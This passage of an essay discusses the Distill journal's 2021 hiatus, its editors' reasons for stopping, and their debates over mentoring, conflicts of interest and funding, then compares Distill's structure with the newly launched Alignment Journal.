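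In practice, the editors continued to give a lot of help. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus (2020) described writing an article for Distill on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Olah and other editors spent a lot of time teaching Greydanus the necessary skills, and Greydanus threw away the whole draft and started again a couple of times. This help may have been given under the old policy, since the new one did not apply to articles already submitted. But the editors wrote in 2021 that every article still needed significant work from them, even though they had cut back.

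### The hiatus statement

On 2 July 2021 the editorial team announced a one-year hiatus and warned that it might become indefinite. Greydanus, Olah, Nick Cammarata and Janelle Tam drafted the statement. The editors would finish reviewing the papers they already had, and authors could still add to existing series of articles.

The editors thanked the many people who had discussed the decision with them, but did not mention the steering committee or any of the four organisations that had backed the launch. They seem to have closed the journal on their own authority, which fits the view that the committee only advised them.

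The editors had founded Distill as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing. They thought that if a journal published explanations, visualisations and interactive articles, their authors would earn ordinary academic credit and researchers would produce more of this work. They had assumed that a journal could confer this credit and that a lack of it was the main thing holding authors back, but after four years they no longer believed either.

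On the first point, they had come to think that a journal like Distill made little difference to how institutions treated unconventional work. The more open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and the conservative ones did not change their minds. On the second, they decided that the main shortage was of effort and skill, which a new venue did not supply. An article took a great deal of work and an unusual combination of scientific and design expertise.

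The editors published no measurements to support their judgements. They did not survey hiring committees or compare the careers of Distill's authors with those of similar researchers who published elsewhere. They were well placed to judge how much work the articles took, since they had done a lot of it themselves, but they knew much less about how universities assessed authors who applied for jobs. Four years is also a short time for a new journal to build a reputation, especially one that published so little.

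The two reasons are also harder to separate than the statement suggests. Researchers decide whether 100 hours of work is worthwhile partly by how much credit they will get for it. If conservative institutions had given full credit for Distill articles, more people might have put in the hours or learned to design diagrams. The lack of credit could therefore have partly caused the lack of effort, as the founders had argued in 2017.

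The editors still thought Distill had done a lot of good through its mentoring, its free article template, the encouragement it gave authors, and the excellent articles that people involved with it had written. They thought none of this depended on being a journal. That may understate the journal's role a little, because the prospect of a peer-reviewed publication was presumably one reason authors came to the editors for help.

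### Mentor and judge

The editors complained mainly that running a journal gave them conflicting roles. An editor might work closely with an author for weeks, championing the article, and then have to decide whether to reject it, which was difficult for both. The editors had already called these dual roles "paralyzing" in 2018, so ending the mentoring policy had not solved the problem.

A journal was also a poor way of choosing whom to mentor. Mentoring works best when it starts early in a project and the mentor and author share interests, but the editors had to work with whoever submitted an article. By the time an article was submitted, its foundations were often fixed, and many authors had not realised how much work remained.

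Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the author offered to make the editor a co-author. The editors were unpaid for this work, and they thought co-authorship would often have been a healthy way to reward tens of hours of otherwise invisible effort. But co-authors cannot independently judge their own paper. Another editor could have made the decision, but the article would still have added to the total that critics such as Kent Anderson were counting, so accepting credit risked making the journal look less independent.

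### The defence of editors' articles

The editors defended publishing their own work by arguing that few people cared about interactive explanations, that those people had volunteered to run Distill, and that a fair number of its articles would naturally come from them. Some editors had joined only after writing for the journal. Each of their articles was also an immense effort to try something new in scientific publishing.

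Distill's editors had held back several articles by editors that they believed readers would have valued, because publishing their own work could look dubious. Anderson's figures could not have reflected this loss, because he counted only what Distill had published.

The editors also suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing, because the readership was large and they received positive comments informally. That is reasonable evidence that people liked the articles, but it doesn't show whether the editors held their own work to the same standard as everyone else's, which is what the critics had mostly asked.

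The editors' better argument was that a journal was perhaps the wrong structure if being one made a useful article look corrupt. An author who publishes on a website doesn't claim that an independent judge selected the work, so critics have no such claim to dispute.

They therefore recommended self-publication for most papers. Their example was David Ha, a machine learning researcher who had used Distill's template with collaborators to publish articles on standalone websites. Such a site needs no editors, and because it belongs to no single author or company, it offers the neutral ground that Distill had promised to authors from different institutions.

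Self-publication leaves authors to arrange their own reviews. The editors thought this would often be an improvement, because authors have the strongest reason to hurry and colleagues tend to give more useful comments when they aren't gatekeepers. This arrangement suits well-connected researchers best, though. The editors recognised that journals can give feedback to junior researchers who have nowhere else to get it, but doubted that journals did this very effectively.

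### Burnout and the decision not to hand Distill over

Several volunteers had burned out. The editors blamed their conflicting goals and impossibly high standards, and admitted they had never decided how much they owed each author. Their reviews had become slow and similar to an ordinary journal's, so they were no longer sure that authors gained enough to justify the wait.

The editors had considered finding successors but decided against it because much of Distill's value lay in its "weird and idiosyncratic vision", which they wanted to preserve. They preferred leaving the journal as it was to diluting it with weaker editing.

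This is in tension with another of the editors' worries, that Distill's existence might be discouraging people who could run something similar better. Closing the journal left room for a competitor, but any newcomer would have to build a reputation from nothing. Still, the editors had done the work, and it is hard to say who had a better claim to decide. They left the template available as open-source software.

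The hiatus was planned to last a year but became indefinite. In November 2026, Distill's overview page described it as a scientific journal that operated from 2016 to 2021. It accepts no submissions, though its articles are still online.

### Could money have fixed it?

After the hiatus, several people argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the thread *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety*, one commenter thought Distill's problems were operational and "entirely fixable by money". The commenter thought fifty hours of a senior editor's time per draft was wild, and suggested hiring less senior machine learning practitioners, designers and web engineers to do most of the work.

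Another replied that a journal like Distill would need at least two full-time editors. The work required rare skill and taste, and a part-time editor who delegated it to junior staff would soon burn out. For the first six months or so, training and managing them would take more effort than doing the job alone. The same person later admitted being too negative and said they would be excited to see somebody fund another attempt.

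Neither commenter had run Distill, but the reply explains why a paid replacement would need more than the 960 hours in the earlier calculation. Two full-time editors would work roughly 4,000 hours a year between them. At machine learning researchers' salaries, they would probably have used up the whole prize endowment within a year.

Neither commenter mentioned that, with hired staff, designers could have mentored authors while editors only judged the results, so nobody would have had to do both. But money could not have changed the minds of conservative hiring committees, so it would not have addressed the editors' first reason for closing.

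### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, which opened to submissions in October 2026, has gone some way towards paying for the work. In April its organisers wrote in a journal post that "the Distill post-mortem is well taken", and promised to discuss its lessons later. They were planning how to convert papers into web pages, but had decided not to support interactive content, which had been the most laborious part of the Distill editors' work, because they thought the benefit too modest to justify the effort.

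The two journals also differ in who pays and who decides, according to the Alignment Journal's account of its organisation:

| | Distill | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Money to run the journal | No cash grant on record | Two philanthropic funds, plus in-kind support from NTT Research |
| Decisions on papers | Editors, each in their own subjects | Eight senior editors, by consensus |
| Power to remove an editor | No published rule | The senior editors |
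| Complaints about editors | An ethics address, an editor or a committee member | An adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman |
| Pay for editors | None | None in the April plans |
| Pay for reviewers | None on record | About $500 to $2,000 a review in the April plans |
| Support staff | None known | A software lead and a head of operations |

Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations but defer to the senior editors on scholarly questions. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead the review of a paper. Seven advisers can see how the journal works but don't normally make editorial decisions, and an adviser who becomes ombudsman can hear complaints against the people in charge. Distill also let people take complaints to a steering committee member, but gave no member the formal job of hearing them. Consensus among eight people should also make it harder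 for one editor to favour a colleague, though reaching it could be slow.

In an Alignment Journal announcement, the organisers said they chose to pay reviewers because they thought the "uncompensated committee" model of peer review was flawed. Under one possible pay scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the review was early and $300 for a public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500. The organisers expected to spend an average of about $3,000 a paper, so 12 papers would cost about $36,000.

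They planned to limit their editors' workload because the work was unpaid. Editors would moderate the discussion and leave the close reading to reviewers. That is a much smaller job than the one Distill's volunteers took on, but researchers would still have to do it alongside their work for other employers.

The Alignment Journal's organisers have also been more open about money. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added more. Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit, is the legal sponsor until the journal can become independent. The organisers acknowledged that their funders would naturally influence how the journal developed.

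When a reader of *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon* asked about support from AI companies, one organiser replied that the risk of real or perceived bias outweighed the benefit. The organiser was more open to personal donations from those companies' current or former employees. This would rule out a sponsor like DeepMind but perhaps not a donor like Greg Brockman.

Refusing money from companies does not remove their influence altogether. Benjamin Van Roy, one of the eight senior editors, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and the advisers include researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In April the organisers still listed their conflict-of-interest policy as unsettled.

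It is too early to know whether the arrangement works. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit a paper. That month the journal's homepage listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three.
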